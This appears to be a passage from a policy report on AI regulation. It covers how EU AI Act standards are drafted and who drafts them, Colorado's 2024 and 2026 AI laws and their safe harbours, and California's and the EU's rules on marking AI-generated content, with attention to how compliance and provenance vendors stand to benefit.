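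The Commission has tried to prevent this. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it described the checklist it uses to judge drafts. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product and not the competence of the company. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against this list. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

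A strict checklist makes duties easier to enforce, but it slows the work, and someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable when software rejects job applicants. That is a political question, and harmonised standards previously dealt mostly with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asked how anyone can translate human rights into technical terms.

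### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who said they took part or whose colleagues said so.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
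| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee. The researchers focused mainly on large technology companies, and found four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM. Compliance vendors were also represented. DEKRA, a German testing and inspection company, had two people on the committee, and Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several. Consultants don't have to disclose who is paying them, so an Ernst & Young employee could be there for the firm's own AI practice or for a client.

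The national committees, which decide how each country votes, look similar. Companies held 56% of the places in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands, according to *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025). A multinational can join several of these committees at once. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries support the same point in a meeting, and later realising that they all had the same manager. Trade unions and consumer groups have a guaranteed place in the discussions but no vote.

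JTC 21's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at more than 200 and accepted that industry was the majority, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. The Commission also said that consumer, worker and rights experts were much better represented than in other safety fields.

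CEN and CENELEC later responded in an annex to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. They pointed out that anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national standards body, and said they had gone further than usual to inform the public, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) describes a task group they had already set up to help under-represented groups take part. In March 2025 that group, which an ETUC representative chairs, sent members a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the answers showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

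This figure and the campaigners' count could both be right, though they seem to conflict. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, only 54 of the 143 people would have counted as industry, leaving 62% in other categories. The answers are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how members classified themselves. The campaigners' method could overstate industry's share, because consultants and company staff may be keener than officials to advertise committee work on LinkedIn. Neither figure shows who writes the text, and an officer on one national committee said that about 20 people really followed the work and at most five did the writing.

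The secrecy also prevents outsiders from tracing influence as they can in a public rulemaking. In New York, anyone can compare a company's comment with the next draft. In the EU standards process, the minutes, drafts and contributions are confidential, so a certifier or consultant could have supplied a whole clause without anyone outside knowing.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), published on November 25, the Ombudsman found no maladministration because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

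The Commission has removed one conflict of interest. It used to hire Ernst & Young to assess draft standards. The firm works for companies that the standards would govern and has people on JTC 21. The Commission's own staff are assessing the AI standards.

### The dispute over ISO 42001

The clearest dispute over wording was about ISO 42001, the AI management standard that auditors already certify companies against. If the EU had accepted it for the Act's quality-management duty, auditors could have sold the same certificate as a way to comply with the law.

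An expert who sat on both the international and the European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the push to adopt ISO 42001 came from the United States and from large technology companies. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO 42001 also edited the corresponding European text. Opponents objected that ISO 42001 assesses an organisation, whereas the Act regulates products. They also objected to ISO's use of "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, which would let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. In the Act, risk means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

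The Commission ruled that ISO 42001 was unsuitable. The committee agreed to start its own text, go through the international standard line by line and keep what fitted. According to the campaigners, the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

The result is a defeat for the companies that wanted ISO 42001 adopted whole. It also matters to certifiers, because an ISO 42001 certificate creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The expert blamed the campaign on technology companies, which wanted to follow one standard worldwide, so the result doesn't show that certifiers led it. Certifiers may still benefit from the compromise. The European draft keeps parts of the ISO text, so clients that already hold the ISO certificate have done some of the work for the next certificate and are obvious customers for it.

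### When the company checks itself, or pays the checker

The interview study *Trust and Transparency in AI* gives some idea of how either kind of assessment might go. Louise McCormack and three colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for an hour each. The interviewees worked in areas such as cyber security, data analysis, product design and customer support, all at organisations that already used AI in their main business.

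Besides expecting companies to do only the legal minimum, the participants described compliance work as a series of quick fixes to satisfy the compliance department, with more attention to whether a document existed than to its quality. Staff bonuses often depended on the company obtaining a certificate, so the people doing the checks benefited personally when the system passed. One senior data analyst said managers chose between bias and profit by looking at several versions of a model and picking one mainly for its financial projections. The hiring-tool maker in the example above would rely on staff in much the same position.

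Some outside auditors also drew criticism for discussing their findings with the client before writing the official report, which gave the client time to fix problems that then never appeared in the record. Ten of the 15 said they had to take other companies' compliance on faith. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers found participants through their own professional contacts, and only two raised the financial pressure directly. Much of what participants said about certificates concerned ISO 27001, an older information security standard, because nobody had yet been through an AI Act assessment. The evidence still bears on the certifiers' argument, because moving the check from the maker to a paid outsider removes the influence of staff bonuses but adds the influence of a client's fee. The Act does more about this than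 New York's rule, since it sets independence requirements for notified bodies and national authorities monitor them, but the provider still chooses the notified body and pays its fee.

### What the delay changed

The Act originally applied its high-risk duties to stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, so the duties are still a year away for hiring tools and 20 months away for medical devices.

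The standards were due in 2025, but by October the work was so late that the standards bodies adopted emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A small drafting group would finish the texts. If the public comment stage went well, the national bodies would skip the final vote, and comments from that stage would wait for the next version. The first version, which gains legal force once the Commission cites it, could therefore leave public objections unaddressed. In December, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments.

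The draft standard on quality management was the first to reach public comment, in October 2025. When the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not yet cited any standards under the Act, so none gave companies legal protection.

Notified bodies were late too. Two provisions of the July law suggest that member states had designated few of them, though the law gives no count. One created the list of codes that authorities use to specify which kinds of AI a body may assess, and the other temporarily let bodies already approved under product laws assess AI. Those bodies must apply for full designation by January 28, 2028, six months before the duties apply to products.

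Supporters of the delay mainly argued that standards were missing. The European Commission based its November 2025 proposal on the lack of standards and the late designation of national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes a heavier burden than expected to late standards and assessment frameworks. Its explanation of the new dates mentions standards, guidance and national authorities, but not notified bodies. Parliament's statement on the May deal, reposted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, likewise says the aim was to have standards and other support in place.

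The argument for delay is strong for face recognition, because without standards a maker must use a notified body, and there may not have been one. It is fairly strong for medical devices, whose makers need an assessor with the right powers. Makers of hiring tools never needed a notified body, so a shortage of certifiers was no reason to delay their duties. They could also have complied without a standard, though at greater cost and with less certainty that they had done enough.

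The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications", its own technical rules, if the standards are late or inadequate. Karen Yeung and a colleague, Shaw, argue that the Commission should use this power to take charge of politically contested standards, because well-resourced companies can otherwise shape them to suit their own interests, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The delay was partly the Commission's choice, since it said in its reply to the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications at that stage and might issue guidance to fill the gap.

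Some of the campaigners' sources suspected technology companies of slowing JTC 21 on purpose, to keep the work at the international level. They offered no proof, and the dispute over ISO 42001 would have taken time even if everyone had acted in good faith. There is even less evidence that compliance vendors wanted the delay. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) argued that companies needed at least 12 months to apply the standards and would get less. Robert Kilian runs the AI testing firm CertifAI, and a later deadline mostly means later sales for such a firm, but he also sits on the board of the German AI Association.

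The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, which would have let a slow committee delay the law, at least for a time. The negotiators set fixed dates instead. If the standards are late again, the duties will apply without them unless the EU passes another amendment.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act mostly exempts systems that were on the market before the duties begin. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 never has to put it through the assessment unless it significantly changes the design, and under the July law, one unit sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but a private employer can keep using the older tool indefinitely, and its maker has a reason to avoid changing the design.

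## Colorado's AI Act: governance software and the safe harbour

The European Commission refused to accept ISO 42001 as a way to meet the AI Act's quality-management duty. Colorado's 2024 AI act, by contrast, let companies rely on ISO 42001 and a US government framework in their defence if their AI systems broke the law, which gave vendors of AI governance software something to advertise. But the act never took effect, and the law that replaces it on January 1, 2027 mentions neither framework.

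### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" in areas such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care. A system was a substantial factor if its output served as a basis for the decision, so the act would have covered many hiring tools that New York City's rule leaves out.

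Developers, and the companies that used their systems (which the act called deployers), had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The term meant unlawful differences in treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. Deployers also had to:

- run a risk-management programme;
- complete an impact assessment of their high-risk systems every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change;
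- tell people that an AI system would play a part in the decision and, if it went against them, give the reasons and a way to appeal;
- notify the state's attorney general within 90 days if they discovered that a system had discriminated.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

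An impact assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, the metrics used to evaluate it, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce that risk. The act set no limit on how far results could differ between groups. A company could write the assessment itself or pay someone else to do it, whereas New York requires an outside check, which guarantees work for auditors.

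The attorney general could demand the assessments, but the act exempted them from open-records requests, so the public would not have seen them. An earlier version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), would have made deployers show consumers the latest results, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

### A presumption and a defence

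In *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon described the act's two protections for companies as "strong safe harbors." The protections applied in different situations.

Under the rebuttable presumption, a court would assume that a company had used reasonable care if it had carried out the act's specific duties and followed any rules from the attorney general, unless the attorney general brought evidence that it had not. The presumption did not excuse a missing assessment or notice. The frameworks affected the presumption only indirectly, through the requirement that a deployer's risk-management programme be reasonable in the light of ISO 42001, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or a comparable text.

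The affirmative defence could excuse any violation of the act if the company proved that it had found and cured the violation itself and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. It had to have found the violation through feedback that it encouraged from users, adversarial testing or an internal review. The act listed NIST's framework "or" ISO 42001 for the risk-management programme, but NIST's framework "and" ISO 42001 for the defence, so on a literal reading a company that relied on these two for its defence needed both.

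Suppose an employer's ranking software unlawfully marks down applicants over 50. If the employer has done its assessment, given the required notices and met its other duties, the attorney general has to show that the employer was not careful enough, for instance by proving that it ignored an earlier warning. If the employer found the fault in its own review, fixed it and complies with the frameworks, it can admit the violation and still win. If a newspaper found the fault first, the employer probably doesn't have this defence.

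### Why naming a framework sells software

NIST, the US government's standards agency, published its AI risk management framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it, so a company cannot easily tell whether it is "in compliance". An ISO 42001 certificate is easier to show a court, though it covers the organisation and not the particular AI system.

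Colorado put the burden of proving the defence on the company. Deployers also had to keep their assessments for at least three years after they last used a system, and hand them over within 90 days if the attorney general asked. A company in that position has good reason to buy a tool that turns the frameworks into a checklist and stores the proof. For an employer with a résumé-ranking tool, a typical governance platform works like this:

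1. The employer enters the tool in an inventory, with its supplier, version, purpose and the person responsible for it. The platform asks questions to work out which laws apply.
2. The platform maps the employer's controls, meaning the specific things it does to manage risk, to the requirements of each law and framework. A yearly comparison of men's and women's selection rates might count towards NIST's "measure" function, ISO 42001 and Colorado's impact assessment.
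3. It collects evidence for each control, such as test results, approvals and training records, and alerts staff when something is missing or out of date.
4. It compiles the evidence into a report for managers, customers or a regulator.

Most of the legal judgement goes into the mapping. Credo AI's founder, Navrina Singh, told the Senate forum that her company had developed "policy intelligence", meaning an understanding of how to turn legislation into operational code. As Waldman found with privacy software, customers may never see the interpretations behind such code. The platform can record that someone compared the selection rates, but it cannot determine how large a difference is acceptable, because neither the act nor the frameworks set a limit.

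Several vendors used the act in their marketing. *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act Passes with Affirmative Defense Provision* (2024), a Cloud Security Alliance post that first came from the compliance-software firm Truyo, advertises the defence in its title. TrustArc's *Colorado AI Law SB24-205 Compliance Guide* says that the act builds on the approach of NIST's framework, and it offers readers a free trial of the company's legal research tool. This marketing is evidence that the act created demand, but it does not show that either company helped write the act.

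### Who asked for the framework clauses

Singh had asked Congress for much of what Colorado enacted less than six months later. She recommended impact assessments for everyone from developers of large models to the companies that use them. She also wanted common tests based on standards from bodies such as ISO, NIST and the engineers' association IEEE, to "take some of the guesswork out of compliance". Colorado's act required impact assessments and named NIST and ISO.

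Colorado did not create the test environments that Singh had called a "safe harbor", and it kept the assessments confidential, whereas she wanted public disclosure. She was addressing Congress, so her statement is evidence of what one governance-software firm wanted but not of what any firm asked of Colorado.

The bill as introduced already had a defence for companies that followed a recognised framework, and the Senate committee's amendment named NIST and ISO 42001. Neither text records who suggested these provisions. The drafters could have taken the idea from a 2018 Ohio law, which offered companies a defence against data-breach lawsuits if they followed a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's. The vendors clearly benefited, but no evidence shows that their requests influenced Colorado's wording.

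One later change did strengthen the position of the named frameworks. The committee's version let a company base its risk-management programme on any nationally or internationally recognised framework. The version that passed accepted an alternative only if it was at least as strict as the act. That condition benefited vendors whose products follow NIST and ISO, but it also prevented companies from choosing a weak framework, and legislators could have added it for that reason alone.

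### Whether following a framework shows care

Supporters of such clauses can argue that "reasonable care" alone gives companies little guidance, while a named framework gives them a list of things to do and spreads practices that careful companies already follow. Colorado's defence also rewarded companies for looking for problems, since those that never looked had little chance of escaping liability under it. This could have offset the legal caution that puts some companies off audits.

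The main objection is that following a process does not guarantee a fair result, which critics also said of Europe's draft standards. Colorado's presumption would also have written into the statute a version of the deference that Edelman found among judges, although the attorney general could rebut the presumption.

The defence was the better design because it required a company to find and correct a violation. But the act did not define "cure", so an employer might have claimed to have cured a biased tool by fixing the software, without reconsidering the applicants it had already rejected.

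Lawmakers could instead require a result and let companies choose how to reach it. The usual argument for this approach is that companies will find cheaper ways to comply (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*). For hiring tools, a legislature would first have to agree on how much difference in outcomes between groups to allow, and New York's council and Colorado's legislature both avoided setting a number.

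Nobody can test these arguments on Colorado's experience, since no company ever had to use either protection.

### Delay, repeal and the end of the safe harbour

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a post by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Attempts to amend it in the 2025 session failed. That August, Polis signed a bill delaying the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, Government Technology reported.

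Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in court. A federal court blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 while the case continued, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the act that summer. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement based on a bipartisan legislative committee's recommendations. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to wider worries about over-regulation, citing the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's own decision to delay.

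The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. It removes most of what the governance platforms had been built around:

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No, but other anti-discrimination law applies |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
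| Frameworks named | NIST and ISO 42001 | None |
| Protection for companies | Presumption of care and affirmative defence | 60 days to correct a violation, until 2030 |

The new law states that compliance with it is no defence to a breach of any other law. The 60-day cure period also protects companies less than the old defence did, because it applies only if the attorney general thinks the company can cure the violation, and he can refuse it for knowing or repeated violations. The period does not depend on following any framework, so it gives companies no reason to buy a certificate. Any governance-software firms that wanted to keep the framework clauses did not succeed.

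Compliance vendors still have something to sell under the replacement law. Developers must document the uses and limits of their systems, deployers must explain adverse decisions within 30 days, and both must keep records for three years. In a discrimination case, the court divides the blame between developer and deployer according to their relative fault, so each will want proof of what it did. Monitaur, a governance-software firm, was soon offering guidance on the new law. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which cover different systems, take effect on the same day, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*.

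The 2026 duties are easier to enforce than "reasonable care" because an official can quickly check whether a company sent a notice. But the act no longer requires anyone to test a system for discrimination. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. For the 2026–27 budget year the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

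The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1. When he published a revised draft in October, he said he would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise would not bind him and asked for at least 12 months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Chamber also asked him to narrow a draft presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision, much as companies in New York had argued over "substantially assist". EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

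Texas's AI act, which took effect in January 2026, still has a framework clause. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through feedback or testing, or through an internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. A company can therefore qualify without following a framework, whereas Colorado's defence always required one. The Texas act also covers discrimination only when it is intentional, and unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. Companies face less legal risk under such a law, so they have less reason to buy compliance software.

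### Laws that wait for the software

O'Keefe and Frazier propose a larger role for compliance software. O'Keefe generally favours more AI regulation and Frazier less, but they agree that AI systems will soon do much compliance work cheaply, including safety tests, incident monitoring and reports to regulators. They suggest that some laws include an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays the law from taking effect until AI systems can do this work cheaply.

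A hypothetical law would ban the export of powerful AI models that could help a novice make a pathogen. Human experts do much of the testing for that danger today, and a small developer may not be able to afford it. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of models, miss no more than 1%, cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every regulated company on fair terms, and produce a summary that people could check. These figures are illustrative.

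A trigger would cap what companies pay and let vendors know they would have a market. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the software does, which would leave the law dormant when it was needed. Officials would also struggle to measure how much a tool saves. The Commission's rejected plan to delay the AI Act's duties until standards were ready had a similar weakness. Under a trigger, the start date would depend on private firms producing a good enough tool at the set price, and companies that opposed the law would have no reason to help them.

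The paper also proposes rewarding companies that properly use software approved by a regulator. They might face fewer inspections or receive a rebuttable presumption of compliance, as in Colorado. In the strongest version, using the software would be conclusive proof of reasonable care and would block negligence suits, similar to the liability shield first proposed in California's SB 813.

O'Keefe and Frazier would deny these benefits to companies that manipulated the software or gave it misleading information. Regulators would need to be confident that the software achieved the intended safety results in real use, and might wait until several vendors had qualified so that no single vendor could dictate prices. These conditions address cheating and high prices better than honest mistakes. If an approved tool missed a kind of harm, every company that relied on it could miss the same harm,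 and under the strongest version of the proposal, the people affected could not sue any of those companies for negligence.

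## Labelling AI-generated content: provenance companies and disclosure laws

Colorado's 2024 act named the frameworks that companies could rely on, whereas California's law on labelling AI-generated images, video and audio has referred since 2025 to "widely adopted specifications" from a standards body, without naming any. In practice, that phrase points to the work of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Adobe, and some of them sell products that use its specification.

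### How the marks work

C2PA uses signed metadata. When a program creates or edits a picture, it records what it did, when, and with which tool. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature against the signer's public certificate.

The provenance record is usually stored in the file's metadata, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and many websites delete metadata when they shrink an uploaded picture. The signature is hard to forge, but it proves only who signed the file. A camera that signs its photos will also sign a photo of a fake image on a screen.

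An invisible watermark is a pattern that software spreads through the pixels or the sound, too faint for people to notice. It can survive compression and screenshots because it is part of the picture, though heavy editing weakens it, and often only the company that added it has a detector. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) warns, however, that ordinary screenshot, compression and editing tools remove watermarks fairly easily, which is truer of weak watermarks than of the best current ones. The same analysis describes a trick that is harder to prevent, in which someone feeds a real photo into an image generator that returns it unchanged except for an added watermark. Detectors then wrongly identify the real photo as AI-generated.

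In fingerprint matching, the AI developer calculates a compact summary of each picture it generates and stores it in a database. To check a picture found online, a tool calculates a new summary and looks for a close match. Nobody can strip the fingerprint, because it isn't in the file, but the developer has to keep a record of everything its users make and can only recognise its own output. Other detectors guess from a picture's appearance whether AI generated it. They need no help from the developer, but they make mistakes and can become outdated when better image generators appear.

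| | Exact copy | Compression or resizing | Screenshot | Repost on a site that deletes metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Survives | Often lost | Lost | Lost |
| Invisible watermark | Survives | Usually survives | Often survives | Usually survives |
| Fingerprint | Matches | Usually matches | Often matches | Usually matches |

Adobe builds C2PA records into its editing software, Truepic sells tools for taking and checking signed photos, and Digimarc sells watermarks. A watermark can point to an online copy of a C2PA record, so a verification tool can still fetch the record after a website has deleted the original.

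### The stricter bill that failed

In 2024 Buffy Wicks, a member of the California Assembly, proposed AB 3211. By June the bill required AI developers to put "imperceptible and maximally indelible watermarks" into the content their systems produced, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). It also imposed duties on online platforms and makers of recording devices. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* pointed out that developers would have to keep a fingerprint database of potentially deceptive content. It also warned that a ban on hosting AI systems without a watermarking feature could force the website Hugging Face to remove most of its generative models.

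A coalition led by the trade group TechNet called AB 3211's requirements technically infeasible in TechNet's *Floor Alert CA AB 3211 Oppose as amended* (2024). TechRepublic reported that BSA, whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, also objected in a letter to the Assembly.

By late August, Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the bill. All three belong to C2PA, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe and OpenAI Support California Bill Requiring Labels on AI Images* (2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wicks about the importance of transparency, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Watermarking Bill Garners OpenAI Support* (2024). In the meantime, legislators had amended the bill and changed its title from "Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards" to "Digital Content Provenance Standards".

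The order of events suggests that the companies got a text they preferred, perhaps one closer to C2PA's approach. But the public record does not show which amendments they requested, so this evidence is weaker than a request matching the changes would be. The bill still did not become law, because a senator had it moved to the inactive file on August 31, according to CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024).

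### What the AI Transparency Act first required

Less than three weeks later the governor signed a narrower bill by Senator Josh Becker, SB 942, published as the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). It applied to developers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and it gave them three main duties:

- **A latent disclosure.** Every image, video or audio clip had to carry a hidden mark giving the developer's name, the system and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier.
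- **A manifest disclosure.** Users had to have the option of adding a visible label.
- **A detection tool.** Anyone could use it free of charge to check whether the developer's system had made or altered a file.

An early version of the bill would have required the tool to cover text as well, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the final act left text out. This makes the law easier to apply, because standards for marking text are much less developed than those for images.

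The hidden mark had to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Signed metadata alone fits that description poorly, since a screenshot removes it. A cautious developer would add a watermark, so the clause favours companies such as Digimarc. The feasibility limit helps developers, who can argue that nothing more durable was possible. Neither phrase includes a test that a court could apply.

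The bill's supporters included privacy and children's groups, and it had no opposition, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*. By then the bill imposed no duties on platforms or camera makers, which AB 3211 would have covered.

### How the standards clause entered the law

Wicks brought those duties back in 2025 with AB 853. The bill changed a great deal between its July hearing (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025) and the text the governor signed in October (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025).

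| | July 2025 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Data that platforms must detect | Any machine-readable provenance data | Only data that follows widely adopted specifications from "an established standards-setting body" |
| Removing the data | Banned | Banned if done knowingly, where avoiding it is feasible, and only for data that follows such specifications |
| Web browsers and advertising networks | Covered | Not covered |
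| New cameras and phones | Mark by default, tell users, and open secure hardware to other companies' apps | Mark by default, but only as far as feasibility and adopted specifications allow |
| Tools made to remove marks | Banned | No rule |

The platform duties start on January 1, 2027, for sites with more than two million monthly users. The camera duties apply to models first produced for sale in California from 2028. AB 853 also delayed the start of the original act from January 2026 to August 2, 2026.

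The act does not define "widely adopted" or "established", and it does not name C2PA. Consumer Reports, which supported the bill, named C2PA and expected the law to speed up its adoption. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade body for device makers, opposed the bill and mentioned its own standard, ANSI/CTA-2125. The association works on formal standards and can probably claim to be an established body, but its specification would also have to be widely adopted, and C2PA's is far more widely adopted.

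The evidence of influence on the bill's wording is strongest for its opponents. The association complained that the bill would regulate before the industry had agreed on standards or feasibility, and the final text made the duties depend on both. The committee also reports that Wicks agreed to delay the camera rules by two years because of concerns about feasibility, but it does not say who raised them, so the link to the opponents is incomplete. TechNet (2025) acknowledged the new references to feasibility and standards bodies but still called the camera rules commercially impractical.

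Truepic was the only provenance company on the final list of supporters in the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The bill passed without the clause that would probably have helped Truepic most. The July text and an earlier version described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection required phone and camera makers to give other companies' apps access to secure hardware for signing photos, which would benefit a company that sells photo-verification software. No published letter shows that Truepic had asked for the clause. Neither Adobe nor Digimarc appears on the lists of supporters and opponents.

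### The 2026 rewrite

California amended the act again on September 30, 2026, less than two months after it took effect. SB 1000, also by Becker, applies immediately. It removes the million-user threshold, so the act now covers anyone who offers an image generator to the public in California. It also drops the visible label and requires hidden marks to be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards", according to the bill page from CalMatters (2026).

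Becker's main argument for the last change was that platforms only have to read marks that follow adopted specifications. A developer could have met its own duty with a mark that no platform had to read, and users would never have seen it. SB 1000 now defines "provenance data" as information in a format that follows, or works with, such a specification, so a mark in any other format no longer legally counts as provenance data.

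Legislators deleted the visible-label option, although the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had sponsored AB 853, wanted to keep it because visible labels are the easiest for ordinary people to use. TechNet praised the bill for preferring hidden marks to "unfeasible" visible ones. A firm called ForensicVB, which cited C2PA in its letter, argued that offenders reportedly label real child-abuse images as AI-generated so that investigators will look elsewhere. Legislators also worried that people could easily fake a visible label and that viewers would assume any unlabelled picture was real. These concerns are serious and are enough to explain the deletion without a commercial motive. But without a visible label, viewers must rely on a platform to show the hidden mark or check the file themselves.

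SB 1000 also lets developers send users to a third party's verification tool instead of building one. This could create a market for companies like Truepic, and with the user threshold gone, many small developers may need such a service. No one asks for the clause in the letters in the committee analyses. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) told clients they would need to revisit many of their compliance measures, so the change also benefits law firms.

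Together, the amendments bring back part of AB 3211. From January, a website may not knowingly offer a downloadable AI system that does not place the required marks. Because the threshold is gone, the rule also covers small open models, as critics feared in 2024.

The film and music industries provide the clearest case of influence on this law, because the request, the matching change and the official explanation are all on record. AB 853 had allowed platforms to meet one of their duties by letting users download a post with its provenance data attached. Copyright owners privately told Wicks that this would encourage piracy, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and her AB 2713 replaced it with a download of the data alone. The Recording Industry Association of America, which had opposed AB 853, supported the new bill, as did the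 Motion Picture Association.

AB 2713, signed on the same day as SB 1000, also extended the platforms' duties to data "otherwise associated with" a file, according to CalMatters' page on the bill (2026). That wording can cover an online record that a watermark or fingerprint leads to, so it is useful to companies that sell watermarking. None of them appear on the bill's list of supporters.

### Who would catch a missing mark

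A missing mark is easier to prove than bias in a hiring tool. An inspector can generate an image, run the developer's own verification tool and see whether it finds a mark. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one continuing failure would cost about $1.8 million a year. That would be a serious threat to a small developer but a minor expense for the largest ones.

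The act has no programme of inspections. The state's Department of Justice told legislators that enforcing AB 853 would take four more staff and up to about $1 million, which its existing budget could not cover. SB 1000 requires a developer that knows a licensee has disabled the marks to act within 72 hours, and to report the violation to the attorney general if the licensee does not fix it or stop using the system, but developers don't have to look for such violations.

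### Article 50 and the European code

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers the same subject and also began to apply on August 2, 2026. The delay to the Act's high-risk duties mostly did not apply to Article 50, although the July amendments gave providers of AI systems already on the market until December 2 to add the marks.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that the content is artificial. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. Deployers, who use the systems, must clearly disclose deepfakes to the public. They must also label AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

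The EU AI Act requires marks on AI-generated content to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Like California's law, it names no product. Its preamble, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes at length, lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints, and allows other techniques. The list covers nearly every kind of product that provenance companies sell.

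The European Commission organised the drafting of a voluntary code of practice to fill in the details. The Commission invited AI developers, makers of marking and detection tools, platforms, academics and campaign groups to take part, so provenance companies could join the discussion. Professors Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess chaired the working group on marking.

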